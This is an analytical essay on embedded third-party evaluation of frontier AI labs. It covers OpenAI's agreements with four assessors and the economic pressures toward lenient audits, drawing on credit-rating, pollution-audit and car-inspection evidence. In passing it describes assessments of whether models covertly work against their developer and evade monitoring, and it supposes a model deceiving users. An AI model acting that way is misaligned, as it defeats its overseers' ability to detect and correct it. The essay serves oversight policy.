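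These accounts leave the central question open, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they don't know the details of the accusation. Both sides could be partly right, since someone could share information with METR in good faith, as part of their job, and still break a rule about how to share it. OpenAI would then have had grounds for discipline, but whether they justified dismissal would depend on what the person shared and how clear the rule was.

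The dispute matters to evaluators because they depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He was relaying what others had told him, and he had just lost his job. But employees who saw three colleagues leave after contact with an evaluator had good reason to be cautious, whichever account of the dispute they believed.

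### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, assessors could talk to researchers and see source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As thezvi pointed out, OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge.

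The four agreements differ considerably:

| Assessor | Task | Length or extent | Main access | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Apollo's general policy is to charge fair market value |
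| METR | Unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and safety documents | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
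| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Work alongside OpenAI's researchers | The inner workings of models | OpenAI's general policy is to offer compensation to outside assessors |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers only one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts its behaviour according to the scores it receives. METR may set its own priorities within that run. In October it had proposed a much broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope. METR has a policy of doing such work unpaid, as it states in its *Featured Research*, but this did not secure it the broader survey.

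Goodfire's assignment is the furthest from an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about OpenAI's safety claims.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the 2025 excerpts, which specify no limits on OpenAI's power to refuse approval.

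A separate restriction covers what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish an employee's claim only if it can verify the claim independently or if OpenAI provides a formal attestation confirming it. Suppose an engineer says that the company ignored a warning from its monitoring system. If Apollo finds no record of the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

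Under the agreement, the company being examined can keep an uncorroborated claim out of the report. The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken and repeating office rumours would be unfair to the company. But an evaluator could instead seek a second source or label the claim as unconfirmed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

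Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. First, OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That category is broad enough to cover most of what an embedded evaluator sees, and is considerably wider than the grounds in the evaluators' open letter. Second, Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo had argued that evaluators should be embedded because some dangers arise long before release, so this ban covers an important part of what embedding was meant to reveal.

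The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This gives people above the company's management a chance to act on findings that the public can't see. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had acted on a finding about an unreleased model.

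### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that colleagues help people find their blind spots, and that an assessor who meets only pre-approved staff loses much of that help.

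Apollo's terms support her point about staff contact. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to report something without management's knowledge therefore couldn't do so through Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees, which helps assessors who already know whom to ask for.

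Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. The magazine argued that no investigation is truly independent if the company being investigated has the final say over much of what investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's description of the terms matches what the assessors disclosed.

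The most serious omission is a check on whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify this, and thezvi observed that none of the four assessments does. Apollo will examine claims about how models behave, and Transluce will examine the tests behind such claims. No assessor is assigned to check, for example, whether managers followed OpenAI's own release procedure.

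The agreements do not provide the employee-like access that Altman had promised. OpenAI describes them as a first phase. Its spokesperson said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Both points are fair, and six weeks inside the company should teach Transluce more than outside queries could.

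OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which should give a better indication of OpenAI's intentions. Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions, which would bring it closer to checking the company's conduct. The two have yet to finalise the details.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons for some of these controls. CNA reported that AI companies worry embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. METR now has embedded arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Accenture intends to work for several developers. An evaluator who learned how one company trains its models could unintentionally reveal this to another. Wider access increases this risk, and a developer that had suffered a leak would probably give the next evaluator less access.

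Evaluators sometimes work with versions of a model that lack its usual safeguards, and anyone who stole one could use it for attacks. OpenAI says that such access requires strict security measures. Screening staff, keeping devices on the premises and removing technical details from a public report reduce these risks without letting the developer choose the evaluator's conclusions.

The same reasons give much weaker support to other terms. Trade secrets can't explain why OpenAI's communications team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A ban on publishing anything about internal-only models protects plans for future products, but Transluce could often report that a model had deceived its users without revealing how OpenAI built it. Limits on whom evaluators may talk to can prevent leaks, but they also let the company hear about a complaint before the evaluator does. An evaluator who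 had signed a confidentiality agreement and passed a security check could usually listen to an employee's complaint without putting a trade secret at risk.

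## How could payment or access change what an evaluator reports?

An evaluator that finds a serious problem can report it candidly or make the system look safer than it is. Suppose, to begin with, that the evaluator cares only about its income. A candid report may cost it the client, while a lenient one may cost it its good name if the truth comes out later. Leniency pays when

r × V > p × L

where

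- r is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report
- V is the value of the future work the client would have provided
- p is the chance that someone exposes a false clean report
- L is what the evaluator would lose as a result.

A hypothetical evaluator earns $0.4 million a year from one developer after paying the costs of the work. Later income is worth less than income today, so each year's margin counts for 90 per cent of the previous year's (a "discount factor" of 0.9). Next year's margin is worth $0.36 million today, the following year's is worth $0.324 million, and so on. Together, these future margins are worth 0.4 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), so V = $3.6 million.

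If an adverse report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly costs the evaluator $1.8 million on average. Being lenient costs it less, $1 million on average, because exposure would cost $20 million but has only a 5 per cent chance of happening.

Doubling the chance of exposure to 10 per cent reverses the result, because leniency then costs $2 million. The result also reverses if someone else, such as a public body, assigns evaluators to developers. An adverse report then doesn't affect the evaluator's future work, so r is zero and candour costs nothing, even if the developer still pays. A rule that the fee can't depend on the findings doesn't change V, because V consists of later fees.

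V also depends on how easily the evaluator could replace the client. Demand has been high since the summer of 2026, so a well-known evaluator could probably find another client quickly. But learning how one developer's systems work is expensive, and an evaluator might accept a loss on the first contract, hoping to recover it from later ones. It would then have more to lose if the developer dropped it.

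Economists have studied a very similar calculation for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay and mostly charge the borrowers they grade. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good. The agency shows its proposed rating to the investment's seller, who pays only if they want it published. Sellers won't pay to publish bad ratings, so the agency inflates its ratings whenever the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from damage to its reputation. It is more likely to do this for large or frequent customers, and when more investors trust ratings without question.

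The comparison with frontier AI is imperfect because evaluators such as Apollo and SecureBio refuse payment that depends on the result. For them, the temptation to change what they report would have to come from wanting another contract.

An evaluator can also usually be lenient without saying anything false. It could spend fewer days trying to draw out a dangerous ability, or call a weakness "limited" where a colleague would call it worrying. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argue in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* that clients can put little pressure on a rating agency when the rules for rating a product are straightforward. Complex products require judgement, so an agency can defend several different conclusions. Evaluating frontier AI also requires a lot of judgement, because the criteria for passing or failing are often implicit, as Brundage and colleagues point out. It is very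 hard to prove that such a judgement was dishonest, so p is low.

### Evaluators that depend on access

The same formula applies to an evaluator that charges nothing, with V as the value of the developer's continued cooperation. A nonprofit might, for example, lose $1 million a year in donations if a leading developer shut it out. With the same discounting, V would be $9 million. If an adverse report raised the chance of exclusion by only 20 percentage points, candour would cost the nonprofit an expected $1.8 million, the same as for the paid evaluator.

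A developer can pressure an evaluator without making a threat. For example, it can offer two weeks of testing where it previously offered four, or cite a security concern to limit access. An outsider would struggle to tell retaliation from an ordinary scheduling or security decision.

An evaluator who is trying to be accurate may also give biased reports. Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, studied financial analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and rely partly on access to their managers. Optimistic forecasts improve that access, and better access makes forecasts more accurate. In Lim's model, the forecasts with the smallest expected error are therefore slightly too optimistic, and his data on individual analysts fit this.

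An evaluator that cares only about preventing harm could reason the same way. It might soften a paragraph in the spring so it can examine a more dangerous model in the autumn. This could be the right decision for that one report, but readers wouldn't know the paragraph had been softened, and the same argument would apply again in the autumn. Analysts at least face a regular check when companies publish their earnings.

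Developers also have reason not to punish criticism. A company that has publicly promised to admit evaluators would embarrass itself by expelling one right after a critical report. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor only months after METR and Redwood had criticised its monitoring, and no public evidence links the narrow scope of that assessment to the criticism. This suggests that r is well below one for a prominent evaluator. A little-known evaluator has less protection because its exclusion could go unnoticed.

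### Donors and the pull towards alarm

Donors can also withdraw their funding. Suppose an evaluator receives $4 million a year in donations, half of it from one donor. Losing that donor would cost it $18 million in today's money, so if an unwelcome report adds a 10 per cent chance of this, the expected cost of being candid is $1.8 million. If ten donors give equal amounts and the report adds the same chance of losing only one of them, the expected cost is $0.36 million. If misleading its readers still has an expected cost of $1 million, the evaluator would then do better to be candid.

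This protection disappears if the ten donors react alike. Donors who follow the same adviser, or hold the same view of AI, could all leave at once, so counting an evaluator's funders can overstate how protected it is.

Donors may also want to hear the opposite of what a developer wants to hear. Many people give to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. If an evaluator thinks these donors would lose interest after years of reassuring results, it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The formula still applies, with p as the chance that someone exposes the exaggeration.

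In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that alarming findings about model capabilities appeal to the media, company founders and social media users, and that a behaviour seen in 1 per cent of trials makes almost as good a headline as one seen in 50 per cent. He points out that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for more use of evaluations. In his view, this gives opponents an easy argument, whether or not it affects any results. He would prefer for-profit evaluators with weaker ties to the safety movement, hired by government institutes or others with no stake in the evaluation industry. Evaluators would then face pressure from clients instead of donors, but these clients would have good reason to want accurate results.

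Leicht observes that developers can also benefit from alarming findings, because evidence that a model can plan and scheme supports the company's claim that it has built something powerful. A developer might therefore welcome a report that its model is dangerously capable but resent one that its safeguards fail or that its managers ignored their own procedure. An evaluator that relied on both worried donors and developers' goodwill might end up dramatizing what models can do while going easy on the companies that make them. Leicht argues from incentives and does not measure how far they have distorted actual findings. But his argument suggests that readers should be most wary of leniency when an evaluator judges a developer's conduct.

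### Shares, jobs and shared beliefs

An organisation can refuse developers' money and still employ people who would lose money if it published a critical report. As Tech Policy Press explains, assessors who used to work for an AI company may own shares they can't sell for some time, or receive bonuses linked to the company's financial performance. A researcher with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if a report lowered the share price by 1 per cent.

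Brundage and colleagues would ban shareholders only from serving as lead auditors. They note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies, and that excluding all of them might leave too few qualified auditors. Other auditors would have to disclose their holdings, and recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. This seems a reasonable compromise while the field is small, though a specialist with shares may still write the most important part of the report.

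The prospect of a future job with a developer is harder to regulate, because evaluators don't have to disclose that they hope for one. That hope can make an evaluator more critical or less. A tester who finds a flaw that the developer's own staff missed has shown the skill the developer wants to hire, but someone who has to judge the developer's managers has more reason to be careful about criticizing them.

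Shared beliefs can influence a report even when no money or job is at stake. Evaluators recruit from the same small field as developers' safety teams, and METR's founder came from OpenAI. An evaluator who knows and respects the people who built a safeguard may need less evidence to believe that it works. The same background also helps the evaluator understand the safeguard, so hiring only outsiders would mean losing some expertise.

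Financial pressure may also influence what auditors believe. *Contingent economic rents* describes an experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the Big Five accounting firms. The experiment varied whether the firm had set a low initial fee and whether it also earned money from the client for other services. Income that depended on keeping the client strengthened the partners' initial wish to keep that client. They then tended to interpret information in the client's favour before reaching a decision. An auditor can therefore be lenient without weighing income from a contract against harm to their reputation, and may sincerely deny having made that trade-off.

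### Choosing among evaluators

A developer's choice of evaluator can produce misleading results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a system is unsafe, and each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing the problem and clearing the system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three find the problem is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A developer that commissioned all three and published only the most favourable report could therefore present the unsafe system as safe about 66 per cent of the time. With five evaluators, the figure rises to 83 per cent.

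Skreta and Veldkamp found the same effect in their model of credit ratings. The highest of several ratings is biased upward even when each agency's rating is unbiased. For simple products, the agencies nearly agree, and sellers do best by publishing every rating because more information reassures buyers. The ratings diverge as products become more complex, and above a certain level of complexity sellers do better by publishing selectively. Frontier models are surely at the complex end, and their assessors don't yet share a method.

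Adding evaluators can make this worse. In Bolton and colleagues' model, two competing rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the second gives the seller another chance to get a good rating. A wider choice of evaluators therefore benefits the public mainly if developers can't choose which results to publish.

The figure of 0.66 also depends on the evaluators making independent errors. If all three run similar tests, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the probability falls back towards 0.3. This makes shopping around less useful to the developer, but it also makes a second opinion less useful to the public.

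A developer can choose an evaluator this way only if it sees the results before publication or can predict which evaluator will be lenient. Contracts that make findings confidential allow the developer to see them first, and an evaluator's past reports help it predict leniency. Bolton and colleagues would have sellers pay a rating agency before seeing its proposed rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. Because sellers could still withhold a rating they disliked, Bolton and colleagues would also require disclosure of every rating.

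Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that disclosure rules can cover everything, because an agency can give informal advice before it issues a rating, and a tiny change to the product makes an earlier rating obsolete. The second loophole would be particularly easy for AI developers to use. They often revise a model while outsiders are testing it, so they could truthfully dismiss an unwelcome report as a description of an older version.

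### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Evaluators can reply that risking their reputation for one contract would be foolish. If readers stopped believing their reports, developers would have little reason to commission them. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, Hunt (2009) calls this the "reputational-capital" view and says it is dominant among legal scholars and policymakers who write about credit ratings. Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies* supports this view. In the model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, but some distortion remains because buyers need not disclose the ratings they receive.

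Accounting offers some evidence for this view. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined how auditors treat their largest clients, whose fees they have the most reason to keep. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a "going concern" report, which warns that a company may not survive. A large client raises V, but its collapse would also do more damage to the auditor's reputation, which raises L. The second effect seems to have been stronger in this sample.

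An evaluator's mistakes are often much harder to see than a financial auditor's. When a company collapses, everyone can check whether its auditor gave a warning, but an unsafe model may do no visible harm for months, or cause harm only after the developer has changed it. Evaluators can also say, correctly, that tests show only some of what a model might do, so a missed problem doesn't prove that the work was careless. Brundage and colleagues write that reports often leave out critical details of the method, which makes independent verification "nearly impossible".

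Once a model is public, thousands of users try to defeat its safeguards, and an evaluator that vouched for those safeguards could be publicly proved wrong within days. An evaluator's mistakes are far less likely to be exposed when they concern models that a company uses only internally, or how its managers behaved. Reputation is therefore a weaker check on embedded evaluation than on tests of public products.

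Reputation also encourages accuracy only if the people who choose the evaluator want it, and developers want it only in part. Their engineers need an accurate list of flaws to fix, but a published report also has to reassure customers and legislators. A developer can meet both needs if the evaluator is frank in private and cautious in public. Rehiring a tough evaluator is therefore good evidence that its private report was frank, but weaker evidence that its public report was.

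Customers can't fully make up for this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation scores as stand-ins for abilities that users can't assess directly. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. A business will notice if a model writes poor code, but not if the model would help a stranger develop a weapon.

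According to *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), concern for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough. By this reasoning, a consultancy like Accenture, with a huge business outside AI evaluation, has more reason to be careful than a firm that depends on evaluation fees. But Accenture's other business includes its work with Anthropic, and an adverse report could put that work at risk too.

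Hunt argues that an agency rating a new kind of product has little to lose there because it has no reputation for rating it. Poor work might damage the agency's reputation in older markets, but the risk would still be worthwhile if the new market were large enough. Accenture is new to embedded evaluation and expects the field to grow. By contrast, nearly all of METR's reputation rests on frontier AI, so a discredited report could ruin it.

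The formula leaves out conscience, which may matter a great deal at the nonprofits. Some of their staff could earn more at an AI company and presumably chose evaluation because they worry about the harm AI could do. That worry will give them a reason not to report falsely, even if nobody would find out. But outsiders can't measure this motive, and it may weaken as an organisation grows and hires people who join for other reasons.

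Without such motives, even a high chance of exposure might not deter a false report. An evaluator can lose only what it has, but a false clean report on a dangerous model could do far greater harm to other people. An evaluator that weighed only its own losses would therefore accept risks that the public would refuse.

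## Does changing who chooses and pays the auditor change the findings?

The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how factories got their auditors and then had other people remeasure the pollution. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Audit teams visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and chimney gases, and reported the readings.

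The scheme already had safeguards like some now proposed for frontier AI. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could withdraw an auditor's certificate for a false report.

Audit prices suggested these safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost about $800. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

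### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 473 factories in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, 233 to the new system and 240 to the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
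| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About $480 on average | $900, fixed in advance |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew about | A random 20 per cent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

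Engineering colleges did the back-checks. They made unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. To set the second year's pay, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, scaled the difference by how much readings usually vary, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

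Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories audited under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93 per cent of factories as within the limit, and 73 per cent as only just within it. The colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

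Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting firms that were already more honest. But it was incomplete, since auditors still reported far more soot readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

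About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a reduction of that size would be about 40 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

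The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those factories had records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The factories that cut their pollution were mostly the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent over. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

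### Why the experiment doesn't isolate payment

Factories under the new system no longer chose their auditors or controlled the payment. At the same time, the auditors' fee nearly doubled, someone began checking their work, and accuracy later affected their pay. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show how much changing the payer would have achieved alone.

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If factories had still chosen auditors paid from a central pool, they could have kept looking for a lenient one. With random assignment at the old fee, many auditors couldn't have afforded to take the samples. Without back-checks, an auditor could have pocketed a higher fee or passed part of it back to the factory.

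There are two clues about the effects of the separate parts, and both concern checks on the auditor's work rather than the source of the fee. First, reported pollution rose sharply, by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, when pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year. This was not a randomised comparison, but the jump came exactly at that point and interrupted a steady decline. Second, the researchers found tentative signs that a recent back-check made audit firms more accurate at factories under the old system.

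The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the view that evaluators would become more candid if donors, rather than developers, paid them. If the developer still selected the evaluator and nobody repeated the evaluator's work, donor funding would reproduce only one part of the Gujarat package.

Under Gujarat's own reform, factories still pay for their audits but no longer choose their auditors. The regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, with random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that helped finance the experiment. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits whom. Factories pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. An audited company can therefore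 pay for its audit without being able to reward or punish a particular auditor.

The size of the improvement is a poor guide to other fields, because Gujarat's old system was so corrupt that almost any serious reform could have improved it. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might shrink over a longer period, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. They estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

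### Fixed prices and a free choice of inspector

New York State's car inspections come close to testing what happens when the price of an audit is fixed but auditors aren't randomly assigned. Drivers choose a private garage to test whether their car meets emissions rules, and the state sets the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to see whether garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

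One additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which features of the car and location the researchers accounted for. Since 93 per cent of cars passed anyway, this meant that each additional competitor led to a pass for roughly one in 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Additional competitors continued to have an effect up to the sixth.

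Few garages would risk their licence for an $11 fee. But most also repair cars, and a driver's future repairs and servicing could be worth thousands of dollars a year. Drivers who failed a test were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. The incentive to be lenient therefore came mainly from the garage's other business with the driver, so a rule about the price of the test couldn't remove it.

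Areas with many garages might have high pass rates for innocent reasons, or because garages learn tricks from one another. To test these explanations, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 facilities that inspect only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a city government or university. These facilities have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were more garages nearby. Among ordinary garages, competition raised pass rates most for the cars whose tests were easiest to manipulate.

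New garages, which had few regular customers, were more likely to become lenient when they faced competition. The same could happen in frontier AI auditing, where many organisations are now entering the market and each needs its first few contracts with developers.

New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on its garages in 2010, revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109. Competition still made garages more lenient, although the study can't show how much worse the cheating would have been without these checks. The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates and did not retest the cars, so their evidence is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat.

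Earlier research in California found a similar pressure. In *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, Hubbard (1998) concluded that drivers could generally give garages and inspectors an incentive to help them pass. The working-paper version, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage where they had passed than to one where they had failed. An independent garage that failed one more car each month lost 5.6 inspections a month in the long run. Service stations and car dealers lost fewer.

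An inspector's bias depends on what the client can do after a bad result, as well as on who pays for the inspection. A dishonest garage could have the opposite bias and fail a healthy car to charge for the repair, but a driver who suspects this can get a second test elsewhere.

### When the people who rely on the report pay for it

Credit ratings allow a comparison between charging the investors who buy a bond and charging its issuer, the company that borrows by selling the bond and pays less interest if the rating is high. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

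While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The researchers compared the agencies' ratings of the same bond, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this. S&P's higher ratings reduced the interest rate a typical issuer paid by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

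S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, such as those with lower credit quality. This pattern is hard to explain without the conflict of interest. But it doesn't prove that the new ratings were wrong, because they were compared with another agency's ratings, not with whether the companies repaid their debts. S&P could have been too strict before 1974.

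Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, suggests that charging issuers may have an advantage, because a contract with the company should help the rating agency get information that the public doesn't have. Evaluators make a similar case for working closely with AI developers. The same report could be more accurate about details because of better information, and too generous in its conclusion because of a reluctance to offend the company.

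In more recent data, neither issuer-paid nor investor-paid ratings are consistently stricter or more accurate. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Differences in the agencies' skill and resources may affect ratings more than who pays does, so this comparison can't show how S&P would behave if investors paid it again. The 1974 change is better evidence of that.

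Other studies compare ratings according to how much money the agency could lose. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, Baghai and Becker (2018) found that rating agencies in India gave higher ratings to companies that also bought other services from them. These companies were more likely to default than others with the same rating. This is stronger evidence of inflated ratings than the higher ratings alone, because defaults show how risky the companies were. It also supports the rule that evaluators of frontier AI should not sell other services to the developers they examine.

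Competition also made ratings worse. Fitch became a serious competitor to Moody's and S&P from the 1990s. Becker and Milbourn found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch grew, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less able to predict default. Fitch did not expand at random, so other changes in the bond market could have contributed. But the result agrees with the evidence from New York's garages, where the people being inspected could also choose among competing garages.

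Investors can partly protect themselves against overly favourable credit ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James find in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand higher interest when a rating paid for by the issuer is more favourable than one paid for by investors. Some companies then borrow from lenders such as banks instead of selling bonds. Investors could make this adjustment only because they had a second rating from an agency with different incentives. The public rarely has a second opinion on an unreleased AI model, and people whom a dangerous model might harm can't protect themselves by charging its developer more.

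Large retailers and clothing brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. Auditors also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, or when the audit team had less experience or training.

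These differences come from ordinary business records, and brands may pay for audits where they expect trouble. If so, brand-paid audits would tend to cover factories with more violations, whatever the auditors' incentives. The study also counted the violations that auditors reported, with no separate measure of how many there were. Still, it covers many more audits than the Gujarat experiment and compares payers more directly.

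Having the brand pay for an audit instead of the factory helps only if the brand wants to know about violations, and some brands may prefer a clean report to show customers. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to the brand would be a business, insurer or government that depends on a developer's model. Such a buyer would want accurate information about risks to itself, but might care much less about risks to outsiders.

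### Checking auditors whom clients still pay

Financial auditing shows what supervision can achieve when the audited company still pays the auditor. Enron, a large American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a major reputation to lose. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

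A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, after its staff destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had long since lost its clients and stopped auditing. An audit firm can be ruined by losing its reputation, but that risk did not prevent the audit failure at Enron. One case can't show that fees caused the failure. Andersen audited thousands of other companies under the same arrangement, and most of those audits caused no scandal.

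The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The act also restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, had argued for making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies continued to pay their auditors.

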